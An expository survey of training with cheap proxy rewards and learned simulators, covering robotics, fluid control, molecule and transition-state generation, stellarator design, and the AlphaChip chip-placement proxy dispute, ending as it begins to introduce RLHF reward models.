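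In the physical test, a Franka robot arm had to pick up a cube. The arm's camera lost sight of the cube during contact, while the simulator always supplied the cube's exact position. A policy trained in simulation succeeded almost every time there but only 40.0% of the time on the arm. Each method then trained this policy on 320 real episodes per run, in 80 updates of four episodes, with three runs per method. The control variate raised the success rate to 91.7%, compared with 55.0% for PPO without simulator data. Its worst run reached 90%, above the 70% reached by the best run without simulator data.

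These success rates come from 60 test episodes per method, and the gap is too wide to be an accident of testing. Its size is still surprising, because the correlation between real and simulated episodes was about 0.6. That leaves 64% of the variance, which is like having about 1.6 times as many real episodes. PPO may have been close to the point where noise prevents learning, so that a moderate reduction in noise made a large difference, but three runs per method are too few to confirm this.

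### A robotic fish limited to smooth strokes

A policy trained only in a simulator has no real data to correct it, so the simulator has to be right about whatever the policy does. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (September 2026), Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues showed that a crude simulator can be enough if the policy's range of actions is restricted. Their robot is a soft fish with a single motor that bends its tail. They trained its policy entirely in simulation and then ran it unchanged in an outdoor pool.

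The simulator calculates the water's force on the fish only from the fish's speed at that moment, so it leaves out the wake and any effect of earlier strokes. To build it, the researchers measured the stiffness of the tail in air and fitted 15 fluid coefficients to recordings of the fish swimming with tail beats of 1 to 4 Hz.

The simulator's weakness is its formula for thrust, which is proportional to the square of the tail's peak speed. A tail that swings with amplitude A and frequency f has a peak speed of v = 2πfA, so a 40-degree stroke at 1 Hz and a 5-degree flutter at 8 Hz produce the same simulated thrust. The simulator leaves out the vortices that large strokes create, which give real fish much of their thrust. The fitted coefficients partly make up for this, but only for motions like the recorded ones.

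When a policy could command the motor directly, training led to the small, fast flutter. Limiting the motor's speed would not have prevented this, since the policy could reduce the amplitude and raise the frequency. Maloney and colleagues instead had the policy set the parameters of a smooth repeating signal, including its frequency, size and left or right bias, and capped the frequency at 4 Hz during training. The policy could then get more thrust only by making larger strokes, and the researchers had recorded large, slow strokes.

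They checked this by measuring the share of the tail velocity's power that lay below 4 Hz. In simulation, it was 97% for the restricted policy and 44% for the unrestricted one. A filter that smoothed the motor commands was less reliable than the ceiling, keeping 93% of the power below 4 Hz while the fish swam forward but only 68% when the stroke reversed.

In the pool, the restricted policy came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 targets in still water and 5 of 8 when the researchers disturbed the fish. It came within 20 cm of 13 of 22 and 7 of 8. It reached some targets almost directly behind the fish, positions that never came up in training, but missed all four that lay to the side and slightly behind. The researchers placed the targets by hand, so the counts don't give an unbiased success rate. They show that a policy with no training in water can steer a real fish, though far from perfectly.

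The evidence that the restriction caused the success is weaker. Maloney and colleagues never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so nobody knows whether the flutter would have failed. They also used different fluid and motor models to train the policies they compared. Because of a scaling error, the real fish had a limit of 6 Hz instead of 4 Hz. Only 62% of its measured tail power was below 4 Hz, yet it still swam to many of its targets. The policy could evidently still work with some movement outside the range where the researchers had checked the simulator.

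### An accurate gradient that led to a bad controller

The fish simulator modeled fast flutter incorrectly because of a known simplification. A learned simulator can have unintended errors, which are harder to locate. Kong and Fresca looked for such errors in neural networks used in place of slow numerical solutions of fluid flow (*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, November 2026).

In Kong and Fresca's simplest case, water or air flows past a cylinder and forms vortices on alternating sides. The controller rotates the cylinder to reduce an objective, which is drag plus 0.2 times the size of the lift force. Because the learned simulator is a neural network, training can directly calculate how the objective changes with the rotation and use that to adjust the controller. Training therefore depends on this derivative, which they call the action gradient.

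They checked the learned gradient against the full solver before using it. From each test state, they measured the gradient by running the solver twice, with a slightly higher and a slightly lower rotation, and dividing the difference in the objective by the difference in rotation. Across eight states spread over one vortex cycle, all tested around zero rotation, the learned and measured gradients had a correlation of 0.996. The table gives the results of several controllers in the full solver.

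| Controller | Improvement over no control |
|---|---|
| Simple law fitted to the checked gradients | 3.83% |
| Neural policy started from the law and held near it at first | 3.33% |
| PPO trained in the full solver | 0.21% |
| Neural policy trained freely through the learned simulator, best iteration | −0.52% |
| The same policy, final iteration | −1.25% |

Kong and Fresca did not know the law beforehand, so they assumed that the rotation should follow a cosine wave in time with the vortices, fixed its amplitude at a small value, and used the learned gradients to find its timing. The fit put the peak rotation at 164° in the vortex cycle, and gradients from the full solver gave 163°. The neural policy first learned to copy this law. It then trained through the learned simulator with a penalty for deviating from the law, and the penalty faded to zero during training. This penalty resembles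 the one in GRPO that keeps a language model close to its reference copy.

The same learned simulator therefore produced both the best and the worst controller in the table. Kong and Fresca fitted the law by using the simulator's gradients once, to choose a single number. Free training used them repeatedly, and each update changed the rotations at which the next gradient was calculated. A correlation of 0.996 around zero rotation is weak evidence that the gradients stay accurate after many such updates. The free policies ended up rotating most strongly at 77° to 122° in the cycle, whereas the measured gradients placed the strongest rotation at 124° to 163°. The policy that started from the law began with roughly the right timing and stayed in the range that the measurements supported.

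In another of their test cases, a learned gradient passed the check around one fixed action but failed it around the actions the finished controller applied. This is direct evidence that such a check is only valid locally.

The single-cylinder comparison can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the penalty, because the free policy had neither. The trained neural policy there also did slightly worse than the law it started from. A case with three cylinders isolates the penalty. The law alone improved the objective by 16.04%. Further training raised the improvement to 17.10% when the penalty stayed in place, but lowered it to 9.18% when the penalty faded to zero. PPO in the full solver reached 17.57%. The available runs could not distinguish this from 17.10%, but each PPO run needed 24 times as many solver steps.

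### Why accurate predictions are not enough

The three-cylinder case also shows that a simulator can predict the objective almost perfectly and still be unsuitable for training. Kong and Fresca's first model used only nine numbers: the lift, drag and rotation of each cylinder. Its predictions of the objective had a correlation of 0.9996 with the true values, but its action gradient had a correlation of only 0.459. Predicting the objective was easy because it is made up of the same forces the model received as inputs. But the effect of a new rotation depends on the surrounding flow, which the nine numbers don't describe. A control law fitted to this model's gradients made the objective 18.04% worse than no control. A second model, which received the whole flow field, had a gradient correlation of about 0.94 and provided the control law that worked.

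Gu and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained driving policies in several learned copies of a simulator and then tested the policies in the original. The most accurate copy was a Transformer, a flexible neural network with no built-in physics. After ten steps, its predicted position was off by 0.21 metres on average, compared with 0.33 metres for a model built around equations for tyres and drivetrain. On a dry track in the original simulator, policies from both copies completed the lap, but the policy trained in the Transformer changed its steering more than four times as much from one step to the next. Gu and colleagues suggest that training may exploit small errors in a flexible model, but they did not test this.

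The difference was clearer on a track with patches of ice. The policy trained in the physics-based copy, which now included a learned correction for the road surface, covered an average of 83.4% of the lap before losing control, compared with 58.7% for the policy trained in the Transformer. Gu and colleagues had included ice in the training of both policies. The same kinds of policy trained only on dry asphalt covered 40.4% and 19.0%, respectively.

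## Molecules and fusion devices scored by cheap physics

Chemists can check a proposed molecule by computer in several ways, and the accurate ones are slow. The simplest is a valency rule, which takes almost no computation. A program infers the bonds from the distances between atoms and checks that every atom has its usual number, such as four for carbon. GFN2-xTB (xTB) is a simplified quantum calculation with parameters fitted to reference data. Density functional theory (DFT), which calculates how the electrons are distributed, is also an approximation, but it is usually accurate enough to serve as the target.

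Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models*, timed DFT at 1.60 seconds per structure on one GPU. Seven faster methods processed between 38 and 366 structures per second. Some were learned potentials, which are neural networks trained to reproduce quantum calculations. xTB was the fastest, at almost 600 times the speed of DFT, although it ran on many processor cores at once while the DFT program worked on one structure at a time.

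xTB, learned potentials and DFT all calculate a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, so the cheap methods are rougher measurements of the same thing. Not every field has such a proxy. In chip design, for example, the usual proxy correlates only weakly with the quality of the finished chip.

### One molecule generator, three rewards

Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation*, trained separate copies of one molecule generator with rewards based on the valency rule, xTB and DFT. The generator is a diffusion model pretrained on QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules. It turns random noise into a molecule in 1,000 small steps. The reinforcement learning, done with PPO, treated each step as an action and gave the reward after the last step.

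The valency reward was 1 if every atom had the right number of bonds and 0 otherwise. The other two rewards used forces. In a molecule at rest the force on every atom is zero, so large forces mean that the proposed shape is strained. The reward was

r = −√(Σ|fᵢ|² / 3N),

where fᵢ is the force on atom i and N is the number of atoms. Each run generated up to 51,200 molecules. DFT needed 500 processor cores to score them during training, and xTB needed 15.

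The table compares results on fresh samples of 10,000 molecules. Stability is the share of molecules that pass the valency rule, and validity is the share that standard chemistry software accepts. Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that are distinct, calculated here from the published product of validity and uniqueness. Novelty is the share that does not appear in the training data.

| Reward | Stability | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty |
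|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 82.0% | 91.9% | 98.7% | 65.7% |
| Valency rule | 96.5% | 99.0% | 88.7% | 57.7% |
| xTB forces | 96.5% | 97.0% | 91.3% | 53.6% |
| DFT forces | 93.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 58.6% |

Zhou and colleagues trained on xTB and DFT rewards side by side, which makes their comparison unusually direct. They conclude that xTB offers similar benefits to DFT with much less computation, and on these measures they are right. But none of these measures is the DFT force, which the DFT reward was meant to improve. The stability score is the valency rule itself, so the generator trained on that rule was tested on its own reward. The results therefore support using xTB to get chemically sensible molecules, but they don't show that training on xTB lowers DFT forces as much as training on DFT does.

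For the same reason, they can't show whether the valency reward is less effective at producing physically realistic shapes, as the group also concluded. The group tested forces separately, but with xTB and for only one trained generator. The share of molecules with low forces rose from about 27% to 52%.

The stability figure for xTB is also doubtful. Another table in the paper gives 94.25% instead of 96.45% for what appears to be the same generator, though the other scores match. If the lower figure is correct, xTB's lead over DFT on stability shrinks from 3.1 percentage points to 0.9.

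The main remaining difference was that the generator trained on DFT produced fewer duplicates and more new molecules than the one trained on xTB. The more accurate reward may explain this, or the DFT-trained generator may just have changed less during training, since the stability of its molecules also rose the least. The loss of novelty matters less because QM9 already contains nearly all the stable molecules of its kind, so a new molecule is more likely to be wrong.

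Some of the improvement didn't require reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues had the original generator produce 51,200 molecules, then trained it further on the valid ones. Stability rose from 82.0% to 89.5%, about two-thirds as large a gain as with the DFT reward, but validity rose only to 93.2%, compared with 98.2% with the DFT reward.

For larger, drug-like molecules, DFT took too much compute to use as a reward, so xTB, which takes less, served as the reward instead. Training on xTB raised the share of atoms with the right number of bonds from 81.3% to 87.5%, and validity from 91.9% to 99.2%. There is no DFT-trained generator to compare with the xTB-trained one.

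### Testing evaluators on the order they produce

Li and colleagues did the reverse of Zhou and colleagues, training only on rewards that take little compute but checking the results with DFT. Their generator, Trèfle, proposes transition states, the arrangements of atoms that a reaction passes through at the top of its energy barrier. At a transition state the forces are zero and the energy curves downward in exactly one direction. Chemists use the height of the barrier to predict how fast a reaction runs, but finding the transition state with DFT can take dozens of steps, and a good first guess reduces that number.

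The reward combined five penalties: for large forces, for the wrong number of directions in which the energy curves downward, for lying too close to the reactants or products, for an energy that is too low or implausibly high, and for atoms that nearly overlap. As in GRPO, training compared each candidate with others for the same reaction, in groups of 48. If a fast evaluator lowers every reward in a group by the same amount, the error cancels when training subtracts the group's mean, but if it ranks the candidates in the wrong order, the generator learns to favor worse ones.

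The group therefore tested seven evaluators on their ability to reproduce DFT's ordering, using three tasks:

- **Ranking along paths.** The evaluator ranked the structures along each of 7,965 DFT search and reaction paths by energy and by force.
- **Recognising transition states.** It judged whether each of 3,550 structures had exactly one downward direction.
- **Ranking candidates.** It ranked groups of eight candidates from the generator, 12,000 in all.

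Ranking candidates is closest to what the evaluator does in training. xTB was the fastest but gave the least faithful rankings. UMA, a learned potential, was the best at recognising transition states. g-xTB, a newer relative of xTB, ranked candidates accurately with little compute and no GPU.

Li and colleagues then trained the generator separately with g-xTB, UMA and another learned potential, MACE. They checked all three versions with DFT on 200 reactions kept out of training. The forces in the first guess fell by 41% in every case, and the number of search steps fell by 33% to 35%. The group concludes that builders can choose an evaluator for convenience instead of accuracy. That holds for these three, but the group did not train with xTB, the evaluator with the least faithful rankings, so the experiment doesn't show how inaccurate an evaluator can be before training suffers. The group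 also did not train a generator with DFT, so the experiment can't show how much better that might have worked.

The reward training took 138.1 GPU-hours. It saved that much DFT time after about 15,000 reactions, which implies a saving of about 33 seconds per reaction. Studies of reaction networks can involve 100,000 to a million candidate steps, and at 100,000 the saving would be about 920 GPU-hours. Scoring with DFT during training would have been much slower. At 1.60 seconds per candidate, a group of 48 would take 77 seconds, before calculating downward directions.

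In a harder test, the generator made 20 attempts at each of 85 reactions between pairs of molecules, none of which was in its training data. The share of attempts that led to the right transition state rose from 28% before training with the reward to 50% after. Most of the gain came from a drop in searches that failed outright, from 25.8% to 5.0% of attempts. About 18% of attempts led to the transition state of a different reaction, both before and after training.

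### Charged molecules and learned potentials

Li and colleagues trained and tested only on electrically neutral molecules. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding*, found that charge makes a large difference. They used UMA, without further training, to predict how strongly two molecules attract each other. Their program tried several arrangements of each pair, used UMA's forces to move the atoms into a resting position, and calculated the binding energy there. They compared the results with published values from methods more accurate than DFT.

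The table gives the average error in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). A difference of 1 or 2 kcal/mol can change which molecule a chemist chooses for laboratory work.

| Pairs of molecules | UMA | DFT energy at UMA's resting position | DFT energy after DFT moves the atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| Ionic hydrogen bonds | 8.53 | 8.04 | 4.90 |
| Ions with molecules | 22.87 | 22.5 | 2.6 |
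| Charged protein side chains | 10.94 | 11.66 | about 11 to 12 |

For neutral pairs, UMA was as good as DFT. For charged pairs, between 36% and 68% of its predictions were off by more than 10 kcal/mol. Recalculating the energy with DFT barely helped, because the atoms were in the wrong places. When Ding and colleagues gave UMA the correct positions, its error on ionic hydrogen bonds fell from 8.53 to 0.34. UMA could therefore predict the energy accurately at the correct positions, but it moved the atoms to the wrong ones. Similarly, one of the learned flow simulators predicted its objective almost perfectly but still gave misleading gradients.

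The protein side chains are weaker evidence against UMA because their reference positions come from crystals, and the pairs move away from those positions in vacuum simulations. Every method that let the atoms move had an error between 10.6 and 12.2, including the one that needs the most computation.

Ding and colleagues found that the median DFT force at UMA's resting positions was about four times as large for charged pairs as for neutral ones. They didn't train a generator on UMA's predictions, but their measurements suggest that a reward like the one Zhou and colleagues used, with forces from UMA instead, would give these strained structures the highest scores. Two other learned potentials also had large errors on charged pairs. The cause may be that such models ignore forces between distant atoms, or that their training data included too few charged molecules. Ding and colleagues could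 not distinguish between these explanations.

If we know where a proxy fails, we can still use it elsewhere. Ding and colleagues tried using DFT for every pair with a charged member, including to move the atoms, and UMA for the rest. This took 303 seconds per pair, with an average error of 2.42 across all 18 test sets. Using the same DFT method for every pair took 615 seconds per pair and gave an error of 2.54.

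### Stellarator designs that pass the cheap check

A stellarator is a fusion device that holds a hot plasma in place with twisted magnetic fields. Designers choose the shape of the plasma's surface, and a simulator calculates whether the resulting field meets their constraints. Cadena and Merlo (2026), in *CHORD*, trained a neural network to generate new shapes that lie between existing ones. During training, a second network predicted how far each shape would violate the constraints, and the generator learned to reduce those predicted violations.

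Cadena and Merlo used the generator to fill gaps between five existing sets of designs, which trade compactness against room for the magnetic coils. A low-fidelity simulation found 8,361 of the generated designs feasible, and they re-evaluated 1,200 of these at high fidelity. Of those, 1,120 (93%) passed with the benchmark's 1% tolerance, and 977 (81.4%) passed under the strict limits. Of the 223 designs that failed the strict limits, 143 were within the tolerance, so most of the disagreements between the two simulations were borderline cases. These figures don't count any good designs that the low-fidelity simulation may have rejected.

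The benchmark constrains five properties: the twist of the field lines, how well the field's shape confines particles, how much the field's strength varies, a quantity related to turbulence, and the vacuum well, which indicates whether the plasma is stable. Cadena and Merlo do not break down the 223 failures by constraint. But in a related experiment on designs of fixed proportions, 47 of the 50 designs that the predicting network had approved failed in the simulator, all because the vacuum well was slightly below its limit of zero. The network's errors were only about 0.001, but the designs were so close to the limit that errors this small hid the violations. When the generator aimed for values at least 0.01 inside the limits, all 50 designs passed.

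Training on predicted violations also helped at high fidelity. In a smaller comparison, 61 of 109 selected designs met the strict limits, compared with 44 of 109 from a generator trained without the penalty. However, the 1,120 designs that passed raised the benchmark's overall score only from 174.6 to 176.3. There was little room to improve, since the five original sets already had 97.8% of the score of the wider collection of known designs. The new designs did offer more choice along the trade-off curve, where the largest gap in proportions between neighbouring designs shrank from 1.25 to 0.51.

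The predicting network was much less reliable when the search was unrestricted. It correctly predicted feasibility for 96.8% of designs it had not seen in training. But when Cadena and Merlo let a standard search algorithm adjust all 81 shape coefficients directly, none of the 50 designs it chose was feasible. The network had predicted better scores for them than for any of the million feasible designs in the data, but the simulator couldn't find a solution for them. They were more than 20 times as far from the nearest training design as training designs normally are from each other.

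When the same algorithm searched only the shapes the generator could make, with the same network and budget, all 50 of its designs were feasible. The generator had learned only from feasible designs, so it kept the search in a region where the network's predictions were accurate, much as smooth strokes kept the robotic fish close to the motions used to fit its simulator. The two searches also had different starting points and step sizes, which may explain part of the difference in results.

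## Chip layouts optimised for estimated wire length

Chip designers care about the power, speed and area of the finished chip, but they usually train layout programs on an estimate of how much wire the layout will need.

A chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memories, and up to millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros. Design software then fits the standard cells around them, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routes the wires. It can calculate power, timing and area accurately only after routing. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2020) reports that commercial software takes many hours to evaluate a single layout this way, and sometimes over a day. Reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of layouts. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations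 would take 114 years on one machine, so the Google team wanted a reward that takes a few milliseconds to compute.

The method, later named AlphaChip, places the macros one at a time on a grid. A quick program then positions clusters of standard cells by treating the connections between components as springs. The policy gets its only reward at the end, based on the estimated quality of the whole layout.

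### Estimating wire length from rectangles

A net is a group of connection points, or pins, that wires have to join. Its half-perimeter wire length (HPWL) is the width plus the height of the smallest upright rectangle around the pins:

HPWL = (x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min).

The half-perimeter wire length (HPWL) for pins at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (6, 3) is (6 − 1) + (6 − 2) = 9. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so joining these pins takes at least 9 units of wire. A junction at (4, 3) achieves this minimum, since it is 4 units from the first pin, 3 from the second and 2 from the third. HPWL always equals the minimum for nets of three pins, but it can be too low for larger nets. Four pins at the corners of the smallest rectangle around these three pins also have an HPWL of 9, but joining them takes at least 13 units of wire. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore scaled up the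 estimate for nets with more pins before adding up the estimates for all the nets.

Real wires also compete for space, so Google's method takes two more quantities into account. Congestion estimates how much of the available wiring space each part of the chip would use, and density measures how full each part is with components. The 2020 reward was the negative of a weighted sum of wire length and congestion, with a fixed upper limit on density. In the version that *Nature* published in 2021, density joined the sum, as Xue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *BBOPlace-Bench*:

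proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density.

A follow-up paper, *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021), tested several shortcuts in this calculation, such as grouping the standard cells and using a coarse grid. The shortcuts saved a lot of time without significantly worsening the feedback. This does not show whether the cost predicts the power and timing of the finished chip.

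### The dispute over AlphaChip's proxy

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared the proxy cost with results after routing. Its timing measures use slack, the margin by which a signal arrives before its deadline, which is negative if the signal is late. The worst slack is the lowest slack of any signal, and total negative slack is the sum of the slack of all late signals.

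The table gives their correlations for layouts of Ariane, an open-source processor. Positive values mean a lower cost tended to go with a better result.

| Part of the cost | Routed wire length | Power | Worst slack | Total negative slack | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.317 | −0.144 | 0.163 | 0.317 | −0.221 |
| Congestion | 0.086 | −0.010 | 0.105 | −0.048 | −0.029 |
| Density | 0.230 | 0.096 | 0.268 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
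| Combined cost | 0.257 | 0.048 | 0.200 | 0.048 | −0.010 |

The critics argue that these numbers are too low to rely on. If the combined cost barely predicts which layout will use less power or have better total timing, lowering it further may improve neither.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for the Google side in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They call the correlations weak but positive for every measure except area, and say that area doesn't count because their method treats it as a hard constraint and doesn't try to reduce it. They argue that weak correlation is normal for a proxy, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal when they predict the next word. They also object that the test covered one design in an old 45-nanometre technology, for which the weights on congestion and density probably needed adjusting, and that it left out every layout with a proxy score of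 0.9 or worse, which excluded most of the critics' own results.

"Weak but positive" is literally correct but generous for a correlation of 0.048, which would take many hundreds of layouts to distinguish from zero.

The table gives some support to the objection about weights. Wire length alone had a correlation of 0.317 with total negative slack, and adding the other two terms cut it to 0.048. Better weights might therefore have helped, although builders would have to measure finished designs to find them. The objection about the cut-off is also fair, since leaving out the poor layouts usually lowers a correlation. But late in training, the policy chooses mostly among layouts that score well on the proxy, so it is most important that the proxy ranks those layouts correctly.

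Cheng and colleagues also published results for BlackParrot, a larger processor. The table shows four of the methods they compared, two of which are versions of Google's method. The published costs match a weight of 0.5 each for congestion and density.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Worst slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −205 | −1,203 |
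| Google's method, "CT-AC" version | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −230 | −1,487 |
| Simulated annealing, an older search method | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −230 | −3,013 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 |

In the first three rows, layouts with a lower proxy cost have shorter wires and use less power, but their total timing is worse. The commercial tool's layout has the second-highest proxy cost but the best result on every other measure. Four layouts of one chip can't establish a general rule, but they show that a ranking by proxy cost can be badly wrong.

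Goldie and colleagues also complain that the critics, in their 2023 study, did not pre-train AlphaChip on other chips, used a twentieth of the original number of experience-collecting programs and half the GPUs, and stopped training too early. These complaints matter much less for judging the proxy than for judging AlphaChip, because anyone can compare a layout's proxy score with its routed results, whichever program produced it.

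Google's strongest evidence comes from a blind comparison it ran in May 2020 on 20 blocks of its own AI chips. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics rather than the proxy, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of chips.

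This was an internal study of secret designs, so outsiders can't check it. Both sides also have a stake in the result, since Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped develop AlphaChip and Kahng co-developed a rival method. If we accept the study, it shows that training on the proxy can produce good chips. That is compatible with the low correlations, because a proxy can steer training away from bad layouts even if it can't rank the good ones.

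### Shorter wires with worse timing

*Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChiPBench, a fuller test with more designs and a way for anyone to take a layout through routing. The researchers prepared 20 circuits for OpenROAD, an open-source design program. They inserted layouts from six AI-based methods, let OpenROAD complete the remaining stages, and compared the results with those from OpenROAD's own placer. Only eight of the circuits contain macros, so the results on macro placement come from those eight.

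Many AI methods minimise macro HPWL, which can be calculated as soon as the macros are placed because it ignores the standard cells. Wang and colleagues found that macro HPWL correlated only weakly with routed wire length and with the final measures of power, timing and area. Layouts from one method, WireMask-EA, had 35% less macro HPWL on average than OpenROAD's, but their routed wires were 10% longer. Full HPWL, which includes the standard cells, correlated very strongly with routed wire length. But routed wire length correlated only weakly with timing, so even a perfect estimate of it would be a poor predictor of how fast the chip can run.

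On one circuit, ariane133, the order was completely reversed:

| Method | Macro HPWL (millions) | Routed wire length (millions) | Worst slack (ns) | Total negative slack (ns) | Late paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 0.83 | 5.69 | −0.98 | −1,914 | 3,310 |
| OpenROAD | 2.69 | 6.83 | −0.50 | −597 | 2,274 |
| MaskPlace | 4.44 | 7.85 | −0.35 | −245 | 1,636 |

AutoDMP had the shortest wires of all the methods but the worst timing, while MaskPlace had the longest wires and the best timing. Wang and colleagues attribute AutoDMP's poor timing to a lack of buffers, small amplifiers that split a long wire into shorter pieces so that signals travel faster. OpenROAD adds buffers when it repairs timing, and it added fewer to AutoDMP's layout. Having fewer buffers reduced area and power by about 2% compared with OpenROAD's own layout, but many signals arrived late.

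This explanation doesn't account for why OpenROAD added fewer buffers to a layout with so many late signals. Some of the poor timing may come from the repair stage rather than the positions of the macros. The reversal isn't typical of AutoDMP. On another circuit, dft48, AutoDMP's routed wires were less than half as long as OpenROAD's, and its total negative slack was about a third as large.

*BBOPlace-Bench*, released in October 2025, seems at first to show a closer link between wire length and timing. Xue and colleagues ran five search algorithms on eight chips and routed the 40 resulting layouts. Routed wire length had a correlation of −0.10 with worst slack and −0.65 with total negative slack. The negative signs mean that layouts with longer wires tended to have worse timing.

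But the second figure mixes chips of very different sizes and depends on a single chip, superblue10, which has the longest wires and by far the worst total timing. Recalculated from the published results without that chip, the correlation is about +0.14. Among layouts of the same chip, shorter wires went with better total timing on five of the eight chips and with worse timing on the other three. With five layouts per chip, this is weak evidence either way.

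### Intermediate proxies that include the standard cells

In *EGGPlacer* (October 2026), Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared four versions of their layout generator on 20 designs and measured how well three proxies predicted routed wire length. They controlled for chip size by scaling each result against other layouts of the same design.

Two of the proxies are versions of full HPWL, which software can calculate only after placing the standard cells. One comes from DREAMPlace, a fast program that places cells by gradient descent. The other comes from OpenROAD, which also did the routing.

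| Proxy | Correlation across all designs | Mean correlation within designs | Pairs of layouts in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro HPWL | −0.474 | −0.420 | Not given |
| Full HPWL from DREAMPlace | 0.660 | 0.520 | 72.5% |
| Full HPWL from OpenROAD | 0.918 | 0.880 | 91.7% |

Among these layouts, those with lower macro HPWL tended to have longer routed wires, partly because of how the four versions of the generator differ. The generator is a diffusion model, and two versions use DREAMPlace for guidance. At each step, DREAMPlace adjusts the standard cells, and the program then moves the macros to reduce full HPWL. Without the study's other form of guidance, which reduces heat, DREAMPlace guidance raised macro HPWL by 42% on average and shortened the routed wires by 6%. The researchers warn that the negative correlation may not hold for other methods.

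Their comparison with other methods does support the same conclusion, however. The two methods with the lowest macro HPWL, ChipDiffusion and EfficientPlace, had the longest routed wires on average. RollPlace had the highest macro HPWL and the second-shortest routed wires, after EGGPlacer.

A likely reason is that a program that pulls connected macros together tends to put them in the middle of the chip. The macros then split the remaining space, so standard cells on the same net can land on opposite sides and need long wires to go around them. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding a second easily computed term to the reward, which favours macros near the edges. Compared with MaskPlace, the method shortened routed wires by 17% and reduced total negative slack by 38%. It also adjusts an existing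 layout instead of starting from an empty chip, so the new reward term may account for only part of the gain.

Full HPWL, which includes the standard cells, takes seconds rather than hours to evaluate. *BBOPlace-Bench* reports that on a chip with 723 macros, macro HPWL took 0.4 or 2.5 seconds, depending on how the search represented the layout, and full HPWL took about 19 or 20 seconds. That is too slow for some kinds of reinforcement learning but practical for methods that need only hundreds of evaluations. An intermediate proxy like this is a good choice when the fastest one leaves out something that strongly affects the target, as macro HPWL leaves out the standard cells.

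It also helps to calculate the proxy with the software that will finish the design. DREAMPlace and OpenROAD place cells by closely related methods, but the same version of the generator ranked best with both tools on only 8 of the 20 designs.

Even if estimated wire length correlates well with routed wire length on a fixed set of layouts, the correlation may not hold once layouts are optimised for the estimate. DREAMPlace, which directly minimises full half-perimeter wire length (HPWL), achieved 7% less full HPWL than EGGPlacer by its own measure, but its routed wires were 10% longer.

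### Attempts in 2026 to train closer to the finished chip

The final metrics still take too long to compute to be used as a reward at every training step. *DiversePlace* (2026) gives this as the reason learning-based methods still commonly minimise half-perimeter wire length (HPWL).

*See it to Place it* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to improve layouts, gives two more reasons to use full HPWL as an objective. Final metrics depend on every later stage of the design process as well as the macro placement, so they don't measure placement quality alone. Many public benchmarks also lack the data needed to calculate power and timing. These are good reasons for researchers comparing placement methods, but they are less persuasive for a company that always uses the same design software and wants the layouts that turn out best in it.

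*PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) bases its layouts on how data flow through the chip and whether the wires will have room, and doesn't minimise wire length at all. Even so, on the five designs that DREAMPlace completed, DREAMPlace's routed wires were 37% to 97% longer than PlaceReasoner-Beta's. On one of them, the back end of a processor, DREAMPlace needed 3.81 metres of wire and PlaceReasoner-Beta needed 2.29. The paper's explanation is that the positions DREAMPlace rates best can force wires into detours that no estimate made before routing includes.

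Of the 2026 work, *PPAPlace* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to training on final metrics, by using a prediction of them. Chen first compared four stages of the design process on ten circuits to find which gives the most useful training data. HPWL and timing estimates from before routing were poor at ranking the circuits' final timing. Estimates made after global routing, which plans rough paths for the wires, gave the best balance of accuracy and computing time. Chen trained a neural network on these estimates to predict power, timing and area from a layout. A layout program can then use the network's gradients to adjust the macros, either while it places the components or afterwards.

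This gives the program information about timing, which HPWL largely lacks, without the need to route every candidate layout. But the gradients also have to be correct for the layouts the program moves towards, and Kong and Fresca's flow simulators showed that accurate predictions don't guarantee that they are.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) learns its reward from layouts by human experts instead. Experts consider factors that HPWL omits, such as power delivery and the space around macros, and their layouts reflect those choices even if nobody has written them down as a formula. The learned reward can therefore capture more of what makes a layout good, but it is a trained model, and the policy may learn to exploit its errors.

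## Language models trained against learned reward models

Learned rewards are standard for language models, though still unusual in chip design. No formula measures whether advice is helpful or a story is good, and people judge such things slowly. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use it to score the language model's answers during training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

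The reward model gives every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

A lead of 1 point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

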